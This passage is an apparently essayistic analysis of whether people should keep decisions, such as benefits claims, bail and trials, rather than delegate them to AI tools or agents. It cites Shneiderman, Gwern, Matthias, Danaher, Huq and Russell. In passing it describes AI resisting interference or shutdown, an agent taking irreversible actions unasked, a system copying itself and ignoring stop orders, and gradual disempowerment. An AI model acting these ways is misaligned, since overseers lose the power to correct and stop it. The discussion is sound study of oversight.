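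The same trade is harder to make in the benefits office, because the software's estimate makes up most of the decision. A photographer can also see a bad picture at once and take another, while a caseworker who signs a wrongful refusal may never learn of the mistake. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (McCarthy, 2024) reports a similar complaint from critics, who find cameras, satellite navigation and surgical robots too simple to represent demanding mental work. Shneiderman also acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of control and autonomy. Until they have them, a vendor can place its product in the favourable corner of the diagram with little risk of being proved wrong.

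He warns against both too much automation and too much human control. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX were so sure of their anti-stall software that the manual did not mention it, and airline pilots had no training in overriding it. Two of the aircraft crashed. But an oven that locks its door above 600 degrees Fahrenheit takes away an option that hardly anyone wants. People can therefore keep control of an activity even when the machine blocks some actions.

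### Supertools and teammates

Shneiderman has held a version of this view since at least 1997, when he debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes wanted software agents that act unprompted, using information about their users' interests. In *Human-Centered AI*, a 2021 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Shneiderman gives computers a "supportive role" and predicts that successful products will be "supertools" and "active appliances" rather than teammates. His models for this role include the control rooms for NASA's Mars rovers and the terminals that financial traders use. His main reason is that people are responsible for what happens, so they need to be able to predict what their machines will do. His 2022 book extends the contrast to robots. According to the *Book Review* (2022) from HFES, the human factors society, he prefers remotely operated "tele-bots" to robot teammates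 and useful appliances to robots with social manners.

The fullest published reply is *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study of military uses of AI by a committee of the US National Academies. The committee argued that a soldier's map is not a team member, however much he relies on it, because it has no interdependent part in the work. A search dog does have such a part, and armies have long worked with animals. A dog can belong to the team without having a human's abilities or authority, and the committee thought the same could be true of an AI system. McCarthy similarly notes that advocates of tools often confuse a teammate of humans with a human teammate.

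Other replies are closer to Shneiderman's view than they first appear. Angelique Taylor, who designs hospital robots, objects in *AI Designed With Humans in Mind* (2022) that robots can do physical things people cannot, such as operating through very small incisions, but Shneiderman also uses surgical robots as an example of a good tool. Most of the responses printed in Issues in Science and Technology supported him, though one group wanted designers to consider everyone a system affects as well as its users. This matters in the benefits office, where software could give excellent control to the caseworker who uses it but none to claimants.

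Tsamados and colleagues defend teaming for a more practical reason, which is that someone who only watches a machine and steps in when it fails tends to lose track of what it is doing. Systems built on language models are less predictable than older automation, but people can talk to them throughout a task, which gives an operator more chances to stay involved. It is less clear whether teams perform better. McCarthy says there have been few measurable examples, and cites a 2019 chemistry study in which people alone were right about 66% of the time, the machine alone about 72%, and the two together about 76%.

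Both sides want people to have the final say, and so does Xu (2026), whose *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* proposes treating AI as "tool + collaborator". The dispute is therefore largely about a metaphor. The metaphor may still affect behaviour, because people probably find it harder to overrule a colleague than a calculator. McCarthy notes that people are polite even to very basic computer interfaces.

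### Four questions

Whichever name an arrangement has, its effect on control depends on what the person in it can do. A NATO working group, whose conclusions the National Academies report, held that people need freedom of choice, some influence over the system, time to use it, an understanding of the situation and an ability to predict what the system will do. An inspector would find it hard to check some of these from outside. Four plainer questions cover much of the same ground, and she could answer most of them by watching the office for a few days:

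- Who sets the options? A caseworker whose screen offers only "grant" and "refuse" cannot ask for another medical report.
- Who sees the evidence? She may read the doctor's letter itself or only the software's summary of it.
- What happens if the person does nothing? At level 5 an unapproved letter stays in the office, but at level 6 it goes out unless she stops it, even though the software has done the same work.
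- What does it cost the person to disagree? Agreeing may take one click, while disagreeing takes a page of reasons, a missed target and the blame if she turns out to be wrong.

A computer clearly has a supporting role if the person can add options, can see the evidence without relying on the computer's account of it, must act before anything happens, and can disagree with about as little effort as agreeing. Few arrangements fully meet all four conditions, so whether a role is a supporting one is usually a matter of degree. Failing one condition badly can also make meeting the others worthless. For example, a caseworker with three minutes per case may have the original letters one click away but no time to open them.

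A calculator clearly has a supporting role. The user chooses the calculation, can see every number that goes into it, and gets a result only when she asks for one. She almost never disagrees with the result, which shows that frequent agreement does not by itself mean that a computer has taken over. The calculation has one right answer, and she decides what to do with it.

A ranked shortlist can look like support even when the software makes most of the decisions. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and the software shows a recruiter the best 20. She reads those applications carefully, interviews six people and hires one. The software supported her choice among the 20 but decided the other 380 cases, because she never saw those applications, they are rejected if she does nothing, and she would have to open 380 files to disagree. Her employer could reduce this problem by adding a random sample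 of the 380 to her list, which would also show whether the ranking was any good.

A risk score does not name an action. A judge deciding whether to release or detain a defendant before trial might see a score of 8 out of 10. The law sets her options, she can read the file and question the defendant, and nothing happens until she rules. But disagreeing with a high score is risky for her. If she releases the man and he commits a crime, people will ask why she ignored the warning, whereas nobody will know if she detains a man who would have done no harm. The score can therefore settle many cases even though the judge formally decides each one. In 2023 the European Union's highest court reached a related conclusion about credit scores from the German company SCHUFA, for cases where lenders rely on them heavily.

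Rejecting a drafted judgment mostly means extra work for the judge, who can sign a polished draft in a minute or spend a day writing her own. The draft also determines which facts she reads first, so she may not notice an argument it leaves out. A court could instead have her hear the case and record her decision before the software writes anything. She would then lose one check on her thinking, because judges sometimes discover that a conclusion is wrong when they cannot write convincing reasons for it. Still, the software would be supporting a decision she had made herself.

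The last case is an agent that acts first and reports afterwards. A manager asks it to reduce her firm's spending on software, and it cancels 30 subscriptions overnight and sends her a summary. The agent chose the options, she knows only what is in its report, and the cancellations stand if she does nothing. This is delegation, and calling it support would be misleading. She may still be in control, since she set the goal and can renew a subscription the next day. If the agent had deleted ten years of customer records, they would have been harder to recover. Requiring it to ask before doing anything irreversible would return those decisions to her and leave the rest delegated.

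### Proposals to keep AI a tool

Some people want to keep computers in a supporting role by limiting which systems anyone builds. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He would allow powerful systems that lack at least one of these properties, such as software that only predicts the shapes of proteins. To prevent the full combination, he proposes legal caps on the computation used to train and run AI systems, together with strict liability, under which developers would pay for harm even if they had not been careless.

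Aguirre's distinction between tools and agents would keep the most dangerous agents out of the office, but it would not ensure that the caseworker makes the decisions herself. The software that produces the ranked shortlist rejects 380 people, yet it would count as a tool because it is narrow and sends no letters.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. People would decide what to do with the answers. The system could also serve as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high. It would then be stopping actions by itself rather than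 only informing people, although people would have set the threshold.

The short essay *Tools want to become agents* describes a problem for any system that only gives advice. If someone asks the system for the best plan to achieve a goal, a good plan will use all the available resources. The AI itself is one of the most valuable, so the plan may well include letting it act. The essay presents this as a fairly weak argument, and a person could reject the plan. But someone who has come to rely on the system's plans would find this one hard to reject. The problem would be smaller for a Scientist AI that answered factual questions and did not propose plans, though a user could still ask it which of several actions would work best.

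Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are less worried about agents themselves. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI: specifying tasks, monitoring systems and checking results. Factory work changed similarly when machines took over manual labor. Besides approving each output, people could keep control in many ways, including audits, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor also think companies will often want this control out of self-interest, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business.

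In their forecast, people stay in control, but computers no longer play a supporting role in many tasks, as when the benefits managers let software grant the straightforward claims. The forecast's weak point is the quality of the new jobs. Tsamados and colleagues describe a cycle in which people who mostly monitor a machine lose their skills, miss signals and become complacent. Managers then see that their staff intervene badly and respond with more automation. When the automation stopped helping the crew of the Air France flight from Rio to Paris that crashed in 2009, they could not work out what had failed or how to recover.

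### Why tools turn into agents

All these proposals face an argument that Gwern Branwen (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, made well before the current systems existed. "Want" is a figure of speech here, since the argument is mainly about economics. It has three premises:

1. Agents are better at acting. A tool has to wait for a person to approve and carry out each step, which costs time and money.
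2. Agents are also better at thinking. Learning and reasoning involve choices, such as which data to examine, how long to compute and when to look something up. A system trained by trial and reward to make good choices will make these ones better too.
3. People who use agents will therefore outcompete people who use tools.

Gwern concludes that a world with only tool AIs would be unstable. Even people who thought tools were safer would have a reason to switch to agent AIs before their rivals did.

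Events have supported the first premise, most clearly in software. Agents that finish a day's programming on their own would save much less time if someone had to approve every command. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI laboratories are making their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

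The evidence on the second premise is more mixed. Language models first acquired their broad knowledge by predicting text that people had written, without acting on anything. One could therefore argue that a tool supplies most of an agent's intellectual ability, and that the rest is a small amount of added software. But training by trial and reward has since made models much better at reasoning, and they answer many questions better when they can search for information and run their own calculations. And if a tool needs only a small addition to become an agent, it is harder to keep AI a tool. In 2020, someone connected OpenAI's new language model to a computer's command line within weeks of its release and tried to make it act by itself. If the change is that easy, a regulator who approves a tool has to worry about what its buyers will attach to it.

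The third premise depends on who notices mistakes and who is harmed by them. A programmer can test an agent's code in minutes, so a coding agent that wins customers probably deserves them. Suppose an insurer lets agents refuse claims. It saves wages immediately, but its wrongful refusals come to light months later, if at all, and customers bear most of the loss. The insurer can undercut its rivals even if its decisions get worse. Competition may therefore favour agents in a much wider range of work than their abilities justify. It can also work against them, as Klarna found when customers with unusual problems got worse service.

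But the premise holds only if anyone may replace people with agents, and the law can restrict this. An airline could save money by flying large passenger jets with one pilot, but regulators require two, so no airline can gain an advantage by dropping one. If the law required that only a person could refuse an insurance claim, all insurers would bear the cost, and none could undercut the rest by giving the job to an agent. Aguirre's liability rule would work through prices instead, by making the developers of the riskiest systems pay for harm that now falls on others.

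Such laws are hardest to sustain across borders. A government that expects a rival to use agents in research or war has much the same reason to switch to them as a company does, and no regulator has authority over both governments. Within a country, the greater danger is empty compliance, because a firm can satisfy a rule that "a person must approve" by hiring someone to click "approve" 200 times an hour. A rule that also protected reviewers' time and access to the evidence would be harder to evade, but it would cost more, and the cost would grow as agents improved. If Gwern is right about agents' performance, voluntary restraint will not last long, and voters who want people to keep making these decisions will have to accept slower or more expensive services.

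## Reasons for keeping decisions with people, and reasons against

Voters would need good reasons to pay more or wait longer to keep people making decisions that a machine could make. Five common arguments for doing so concern responsibility, legitimacy, reciprocity between judge and judged, the correction of mistaken goals, and people's capacity to decide. The main argument against is that machines sometimes decide better.

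### Someone to answer for the harm

In law and everyday morality, someone usually answers for the harm a machine does. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn would upset this. His reasoning supplies the first three steps here, and people who want to keep decisions in human hands have to add the fourth:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over its cause, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
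2. Nobody has that much control over a machine that goes on learning while in use.
3. Such machines will therefore cause some harms for which nobody is responsible.
4. A society should not accept harms of this kind from important decisions.
5. Therefore, people should make important decisions themselves.

Matthias argues that machines that change their own behaviour create a responsibility gap, in which nobody has enough control or knowledge to answer fairly for the harm. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. An instruction manual divides responsibility in the same way, because the buyer learns from it what the machine will do and so can control it. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own behaviour. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive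 waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a costly meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had adjusted its own settings since it left the factory. Better engineering would not remove all such errors, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some.

Matthias thinks having an expert check every output would defeat the purpose of using a machine. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. The program would be unnecessary if a pathologist had to be there to check it. He also thinks giving up learning machines is unrealistic, so he asks for changes in morality and law instead.

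The second premise is open to doubt, because a person can be responsible for taking a risk without being able to predict the particular harm. Someone who lets a half-trained dog loose in a playground doesn't know which child it will bite. Matthias partly concedes this in a note, saying that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. But he replies that statistics don't settle who should be held responsible for a particular error, since someone may still get stuck even if 97% of elevators work almost perfectly.

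That reply works for a manufacturer who has tested the elevator and warned its customers, but the harm then looks like an ordinary accident. Matthias himself describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a sandstorm. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the cost.

A wrongly refused benefits claim differs from a lost Mars vehicle because the claimant wants someone to explain the refusal and put it right, as well as the money that insurance could repay. Someone can have a duty to explain and repair a decision they didn't control, even though they wouldn't deserve blame for it. For example, a manager who takes over the benefits office on Monday can owe explanations for letters sent the previous Friday. The office can therefore close much of the gap in responsibility by giving someone this duty, along with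 the information and power to carry it out.

Pope Leo XIV makes a religious version of the responsibility argument. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. In October he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, and that the world now needs institutions to put ethical principles into practice. People who don't share his faith can share his worry about personhood, since a company could try to blame its software if the law treated software as a person.

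The Holy See had earlier taken a stricter line on weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list it among those who think it wrong in principle for a machine to control a person's life or death, however advanced the machine is. This objection would still apply even if a general accepted full responsibility for every shot. Leo's call for oversight is less demanding, because oversight allows a machine to act as long as people can correct and stop it.

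### Decisions people can understand

A government could name someone to answer for every decision and still leave the public unable to follow any of them. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part. His argument is short:

1. Legitimate decision procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
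2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both.
3. Therefore, this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

A procedure is legitimate if it has the right to exercise authority over people's lives. Danaher thinks legitimacy depends partly on results and partly on how the procedure treats people. If only results mattered, a court could justify cruelty to witnesses whenever it led to more accurate verdicts. He models his argument on one by the philosopher David Estlund about government by the wisest citizens. Estlund held that even if they would govern better, they would need to justify their power with reasons everyone else could follow.

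Danaher gives the example of some Amazon warehouses, where software assigns each item to any shelf with space. Very different products end up side by side, and workers can find them only by following a route that the software plots. People understand that the purpose is to save space and time, but nobody could keep track of the details. Danaher argues that this level of understanding is not enough in government. Taxpayers should be able to examine and challenge the factors an auditing system uses, not just know that it picks out likely tax evaders. Secrecy laws often prevent this, and even the programmers may be unable to explain what a system has learned, especially when it depends on many other systems.

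The legal scholar Aziz Huq gives a reason to doubt the second premise. *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) questions whether machines are harder to understand than people. It cites a study of American asylum cases in which the relevant facts explained only about a third of the outcomes. Investigators can also test software in ways they cannot test a judge, for example by changing one fact at a time and running the case again.

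Such a test can show which facts mattered, but not whether they should have. A claimant can tell a caseworker that a rule makes no sense in her situation, but she cannot argue with a test. Danaher's argument is therefore more convincing about taking part in decisions than about understanding them. But people can also take part earlier, when a legislature debates the rules, and for most claimants that may matter more than a conversation with someone who has to apply them.

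*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* challenges the first premise instead, arguing that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to further wrongs, such as violations of the public's rights. This may be correct, but most of the practical argument still holds, because a claimant who cannot find out why the office refused her cannot tell whether it violated her rights.

Danaher treats the loss of participation and understanding as serious, but he weighs it against better results and sometimes fairer treatment, and does not conclude that governments should abandon algorithms. Tax agencies are often short of staff, and software can find patterns of evasion that people miss. Danaher also takes seriously Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious biases. Zarsky suggests that privileged people may prefer human discretion because it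 tends to favour them. Danaher is more cautious, since programmers can build their own biases into software.

### Judges who could be defendants

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, object to machine judges in a way that would apply even if the machines were accurate and easy to understand:

1. In a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves.
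2. A machine is not open to it, because it cannot stand trial or go to prison as a person can.
3. Therefore, machines should not judge people, even if they would do it better.

They call the requirement in the first premise "role-reversibility", and their main example is the criminal jury. A juror could one day be a defendant, so she decides the case knowing that she might have been in the defendant's place. In their view, this makes the verdict a form of self-government. They add that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it also has robot defendants.

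In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), the same two writers argue that role-reversibility also makes mercy easier. They consider mercy central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, makes the milder claim that mercy will be "far harder to automate". The reason given is that justice is about what people deserve, while mercy is by definition undeserved and legal rules cannot fully explain it.

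Some simple attempts to automate mercy seem to fail. If software shortened the sentence of every defendant who apologized, defendants would soon treat the reduction as something they had earned. If it shortened one sentence in twenty at random, the reduction would be a matter of luck. But human mercy can be unfair too, since a judge may find it easier to pity someone who reminds her of her son.

In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) disputes the first premise. He accepts that role-reversibility is necessary for human judges, but argues that it serves further ends that AI judges might achieve in another way. If one of those ends is to stop judges from favouring their own social class, an AI judge might not need to be at risk of prison to treat defendants equally, because it belongs to no class.

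Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that judgment by one's equals is valuable in itself. This is coherent, but it would also rule out many human decisions. A citizen who decides asylum claims will almost certainly never be a refugee, and few people think this disqualifies him. The argument is strongest in criminal law, where the state condemns someone in the name of the whole community and almost anyone could face an accusation.

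### The power to change a goal

The next argument is about goals rather than individual decisions:

1. The goals that people give a system may be wrong, or may become wrong as circumstances change.
2. People often discover this only when they see the results.
3. They can correct the mistake only if they have kept the power to change the goals.
4. Therefore, people should keep that power.

Nyholm (2022) recounts in *A new control problem?* that the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the danger the "King Midas problem". Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and saw his mistake only when his food and family did. This is also why Chin and colleagues include resetting goals in their definition of control. If Midas could have withdrawn his wish after the first meal, he would have lost very little.

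The difficulty with the third premise is that people who can correct a bad goal can also replace a good one. A new government might set the benefits software to refuse claims from regions that voted against it. Software that nobody could alter would prevent this. Constitutions restrict later governments for similar reasons, and Germany's forbids amendments that affect the principle of human dignity.

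A country can make its goals hard to change without making change impossible, for example by requiring two votes with an election in between. If one government makes a bad change, the next can reverse it as long as the power to change the goals still exists, but every later generation has to live with a bad goal that people have locked in.

People also need to hear about failures in time, and Wiener's bottle manufacturer did not. Somebody in the benefits office therefore has to read the complaints, even if software answers them.

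### Staying able to decide

People might also keep the right to decide but forget how to do it:

1. Deciding well is a skill that people keep only through practice.
2. When machines make the decisions, people get less practice.
3. People will still need the skill when a machine fails, or when they have to judge whether it is doing a good job.
4. Therefore, people should go on making enough decisions to keep the skill.

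People worry about cases like the Air France crew, who could not recover when their automation stopped helping. The third premise is more contentious. Societies have lost many skills without much harm, and Huq compares machine learning with cars, calculators and telescopes, all of which exceed human abilities. If software assesses claims better than caseworkers do, the office may no longer need their skill, just as it no longer needs clerks who can add long columns of figures.

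The comparison with calculators is only partly convincing, because anyone can check a calculation with a second calculator. To check whether a woman with an unusual illness is "unable to work", the office needs people who understand both the law and her condition. If it no longer has such people, it cannot know whether the software still makes good decisions.

But people can practise without controlling every real decision, as pilots do in flight simulators. The office could have its caseworkers decide one file in twenty before seeing the software's draft. This would keep them in practice, and the managers could examine each case where the caseworker's decision differed from the draft.

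### When the machine decides better

Someone who wants machines to make more decisions can also start from what people deserve:

1. People have a strong claim to whichever method makes the fewest serious mistakes about them.
2. For some decisions, machines make fewer than people do.
3. If people decide instead, or can override the machine, some of those mistakes will return.
4. Therefore, human control of those decisions costs some people their money, their liberty or their lives.

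The best-known evidence comes from bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant will await trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied several hundred thousand such cases in New York City from 2008 to 2013. Under state law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained a model to predict this risk from information such as the charge and the defendant's criminal record, then tested it on other cases.

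The researchers could not know what jailed defendants would have done if released. But cases reached judges more or less by chance, and some judges released many more defendants than others. The researchers therefore took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the model choose which of them to jail, until its jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. This let them compare the model's choices with the stricter judges' choices on similar groups of defendants.

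In the study's simulations, using the model could have reduced crime, which here mainly means failing to return to court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Alternatively, it could have reduced the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. It could have reduced racial disparities at the same time. The study is now old, and the model was far simpler than current AI systems.

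Huq considers the bail example ambiguous, because the benefits depend on how the rest of the justice system responds to a more precise tool. Police, prosecutors and judges might not use coercion less often or more wisely. New York would also have had to choose among fewer missed court dates, emptier jails or some of each. Someone would have had to make that choice even with a perfectly accurate model, because predictions don't determine which result is preferable.

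Kusano and colleagues (2025), researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo, compared the crash rate of its cars over 56.7 million miles without a person at the wheel to estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The robotaxis had about 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. If this holds more widely, a law requiring a human driver would lead to more deaths.

Following public preferences can also lead to worse results. Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Huq recounts that in 2018 the city gave it up under pressure from the community and let people choose where to look, and they found defective pipes far less often.

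### Huq's alternative

Huq examines the main grounds for a right to a human decision, including accuracy, people's interest in taking part, and the wish for individual attention. He concludes that none of them supports such a right in general, and that people should instead have a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Statisticians call a risk score well calibrated if, for example, about 30 in every 100 people with a score of 30% go on to do what it predicts. Huq uses the term more broadly, to include due process, privacy and equality.

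A key question for Huq is whether a machine's flaws are easier to find and fix than a person's. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Nobody noticed the mistake until one conscientious person looked into it. A right to a human decision would have given Taylor someone to review her case. The right Huq proposes would require the agency to improve the check, which would also help people who never complain. The two remedies work best together, because the agency cannot fix a fault that nobody has noticed.

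In Huq's view, machines suit decisions that officials make in large numbers, with enough past cases to learn from, such as those about welfare or bail, but not decisions that require moral judgment or for which there is nothing measurable to predict. In one study he cites, a model could predict which patients would live long enough to benefit from a hip replacement, but not how much the operation would help each of them, so it could not be used to decide who should go first.

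Solove and Matsumi (2024) go further, arguing that automated systems often rely too much on what people can count, and that this changes the decision itself. In the benefits office, the question "Is she too ill to work?" could turn into "Do her records resemble those of people we paid before?" A machine may then outperform the caseworkers only because its task is easier. This is a good objection to the second premise of the accuracy argument when the law requires a judgment. It is weaker for bail in New York, where the law required a prediction.

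Huq based his limits on the technology of 2020, when he saw no suggestion that machine learning could answer ethical questions. Language models now answer such questions fluently, so this limit weakens as machines improve, as does Licklider's division of work.

### Control over another agent

Nyholm thinks that whether control is good depends on who controls whom. Many philosophers have considered self-control good in itself, and Kant counted it as part of a person's inner worth. But controlling another adult is usually wrong, and slavery is the extreme case. If an AI system were a person, people would face what Nyholm calls a "control dilemma", because losing control of the system might be dangerous and keeping control might be immoral.

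Nyholm doubts that robots will ever have minds like ours, but he thinks complete control over a very humanlike robot would still be distasteful because it would symbolise control over a person. He advises against making robots humanlike without a strong reason.

In a reply that Chin and colleagues summarise, Vacek (2023) suggests that people should want considerable but limited control over AI. Teachers and employers who stay within their roles have this kind of control over other people, and few object to it. The comparison eases the dilemma but does not remove it, since an employee, unlike an AI, can resign.

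The dilemma has little bearing on the benefits software, which does not resemble a person. Nyholm suggests that an organisation acts through the AI it uses, so controlling the AI is a form of self-control. Control over an agent is also different from control over decisions. A country could conclude that some AI systems deserved their freedom and still not let them decide benefits claims, just as it does not let most of its citizens decide them.

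### A machine judge with no one above it

An extreme case can show how much each argument supports. Suppose a country's courts hear 10,000 criminal trials a year, and human judges reach the wrong verdict in 1,000 of them. The country replaces the judges with a machine that gets only 100 wrong. Anyone who disagrees with a verdict can appeal only to the same machine.

Accuracy is a strong reason to use the machine, which spares 900 defendants or victims a wrong verdict every year. Adding human appeal judges might make the system less accurate. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* gives the example of wealthy parents who appeal against grades that their children deserved. If they persuade fallible reviewers to raise the grades, the total number of errors rises. The essay therefore argues that reviewers should look at a system's overall performance as well as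 individual cases.

But the country has to know that the machine makes only 100 errors, which means someone must have compared its verdicts with other evidence, such as DNA tests or later confessions. If the machine alone decides whether its old verdicts were right, then after a few years the figure of 100 rests only on the machine's own verdicts. The accuracy argument therefore supports using the machine, but only with an outside check on its record. A second machine could do some of the checking, but people would still have to decide what counts as a mistake.

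People need to be able to correct unjust rules even if a computer applies them with perfect accuracy. Sex between men was a crime in England and Wales until 1967. A perfectly accurate judge would have convicted more of the men who broke that law, so its accuracy would have made the injustice worse. To correct such an injustice, people need the power to change the law and to replace the judge, but they do not need to decide each case.

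The legitimacy argument still partly holds. The machine might give clearer explanations of its verdicts than any human judge and let defendants speak for as long as they liked. It would be the final authority, as a country's highest court is today. The important difference is that people can appoint new judges and pass new laws when they dislike what the court does. If they had the same power over the machine, their control of the rules, along with each defendant's right to reasons he can challenge, would mostly meet Danaher's demand for participation.

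The responsibility argument also does not require a human judge in every trial. The minister who installed the machine is responsible for choosing it, but she cannot correct a wrong verdict if only the machine can reopen a case. A person must therefore be able to reopen individual cases, pay compensation and suspend the machine, but could let thousands of ordinary verdicts stand.

The argument for preserving people's capacity to judge still holds, mainly because the other arguments depend on it. After thirty years without human judges, a country might have nobody who could tell whether the machine deciding its cases was still applying the law properly. To prevent this, it would need to keep training some people and have them decide a sample of cases, though their verdicts would not have to be binding.

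Only the reciprocity argument supports a human decision in every case, and it does so mainly for criminal punishment. The country would have to accept 900 more wrong verdicts a year to have judges who could themselves be defendants, and that would be hard to explain to an innocent person in prison. A better arrangement would let the machine reach the verdict and then let a jury reduce the sentence, but never increase it. The jury would be too lenient with some guilty people, but it could not make an innocent person's punishment worse.

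## How this goal differs from technical control of AI

Engineers might be able to switch off the machine judge at any time, but this ability would not help a wrongly convicted defendant unless someone with authority over the courts told them to use it. Much writing about AI uses "control" to mean this technical control, which is the ability of whoever builds or runs an AI system to make it behave as intended and to stop it. Alignment is the match between what the system pursues and what its developers, its users or society want. How well a system is aligned does not determine whether anyone can stop it.

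Chin and colleagues complain that writers often equate losing control of AI systems with losing the ability to shape the world, without explaining how one leads to the other. The assumption that people who control their AI systems also control their own future needs an argument too.

### Russell's problem of control

Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* starts from what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. This leads to the King Midas problem, because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. A capable machine may also acquire resources and resist interference, because both help it achieve almost any fixed objective. For example, Russell argues that social media software that maximises clicks learns to manipulate people so that their clicking becomes more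 predictable.

Stuart Russell proposes building machines on three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. One result is that the machine has a reason to let people switch it off.

Suppose an assistant estimates a 70% chance that a plan is worth +10 to its user and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. If the assistant acts at once, the average value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If it proposes the plan first and the user stops it whenever it is bad for her, the average is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. In general, if U is the plan's value to her, E[max(U, 0)] is at least as large as both E[U], the value of acting at once, and 0, the value of doing nothing. The advantage disappears if the assistant is certain about U, and it shrinks if the user often misjudges her interests.

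The simplest version of this theory has one human and one robot. Russell calls it an open problem how a machine should decide when its actions affect several people. This is most of the difficulty in the benefits office, because the minister, the caseworker and the claimant want different things. The mathematics works equally well whichever of them the designer treats as "the human".

According to *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), the people who decide how an AI system is aligned could in principle use it to coerce its users, although whether they do depends on background conditions. One such condition is presumably whether users can switch to another system.

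### Four combinations

The public, in what follows, means the people who live under a decision, acting through elections, legislatures, courts and similar bodies. Whether it can set, achieve and change its goals is a separate question from whether engineers can control the software, so there are four possible combinations:

| | Public in control of decisions | Public not in control of decisions |
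|---|---|---|
| AI systems technically controllable | A city drops its pipe-finding software when residents object | A president uses obedient surveillance software to find and jail opponents |
| AI systems not technically controllable | A legislature bans benefits software that keeps inventing medical facts, and caseworkers decide the claims | An AI system that runs essential services copies itself around the world and ignores orders to stop |

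The city is Flint, Michigan, where the public was in control even though its choice led to worse results.

The ban on unreliable benefits software shows that the public can sometimes stay in control without technical control. Chin and colleagues similarly hold that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. But a ban works only if the software stays out of the office, so it would be much less useful against a system that could act on its own from somewhere else.

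Most discussion of "loss of control" concerns something like a runaway AI system. Surveillance software used by a president gets less attention. It does what its operator intends, and he can turn it off, so it might pass every test its engineers ran.

### Gradual disempowerment

No president or plotter is necessary for the public to lose control of obedient machines. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that it could happen step by step:

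1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does more of the work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
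5. Problems in one system spread to the others, as when companies use their wealth to change laws.
6. People may eventually be unable to command resources or influence what happens.

About 60% of US GDP goes to labor, and consumer spending equals about 70%. Firms therefore mostly pay people to make things for other people. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their wages, and without extensive redistribution, firms would have little reason to serve them.

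People could lose influence even while getting richer. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,400 while household spending grows from 70 to 140. Households can buy twice as much, but their share of the economy has fallen from 70% to 10%, and most firms now serve other customers. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people might lack necessities in a wealthy economy because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

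States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may have done more than elections to make governments serve their citizens. Their evidence includes "rentier states", which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore the public. A government that taxed AI companies and automated its police would also have less reason to fear a strike or officers who refused orders.

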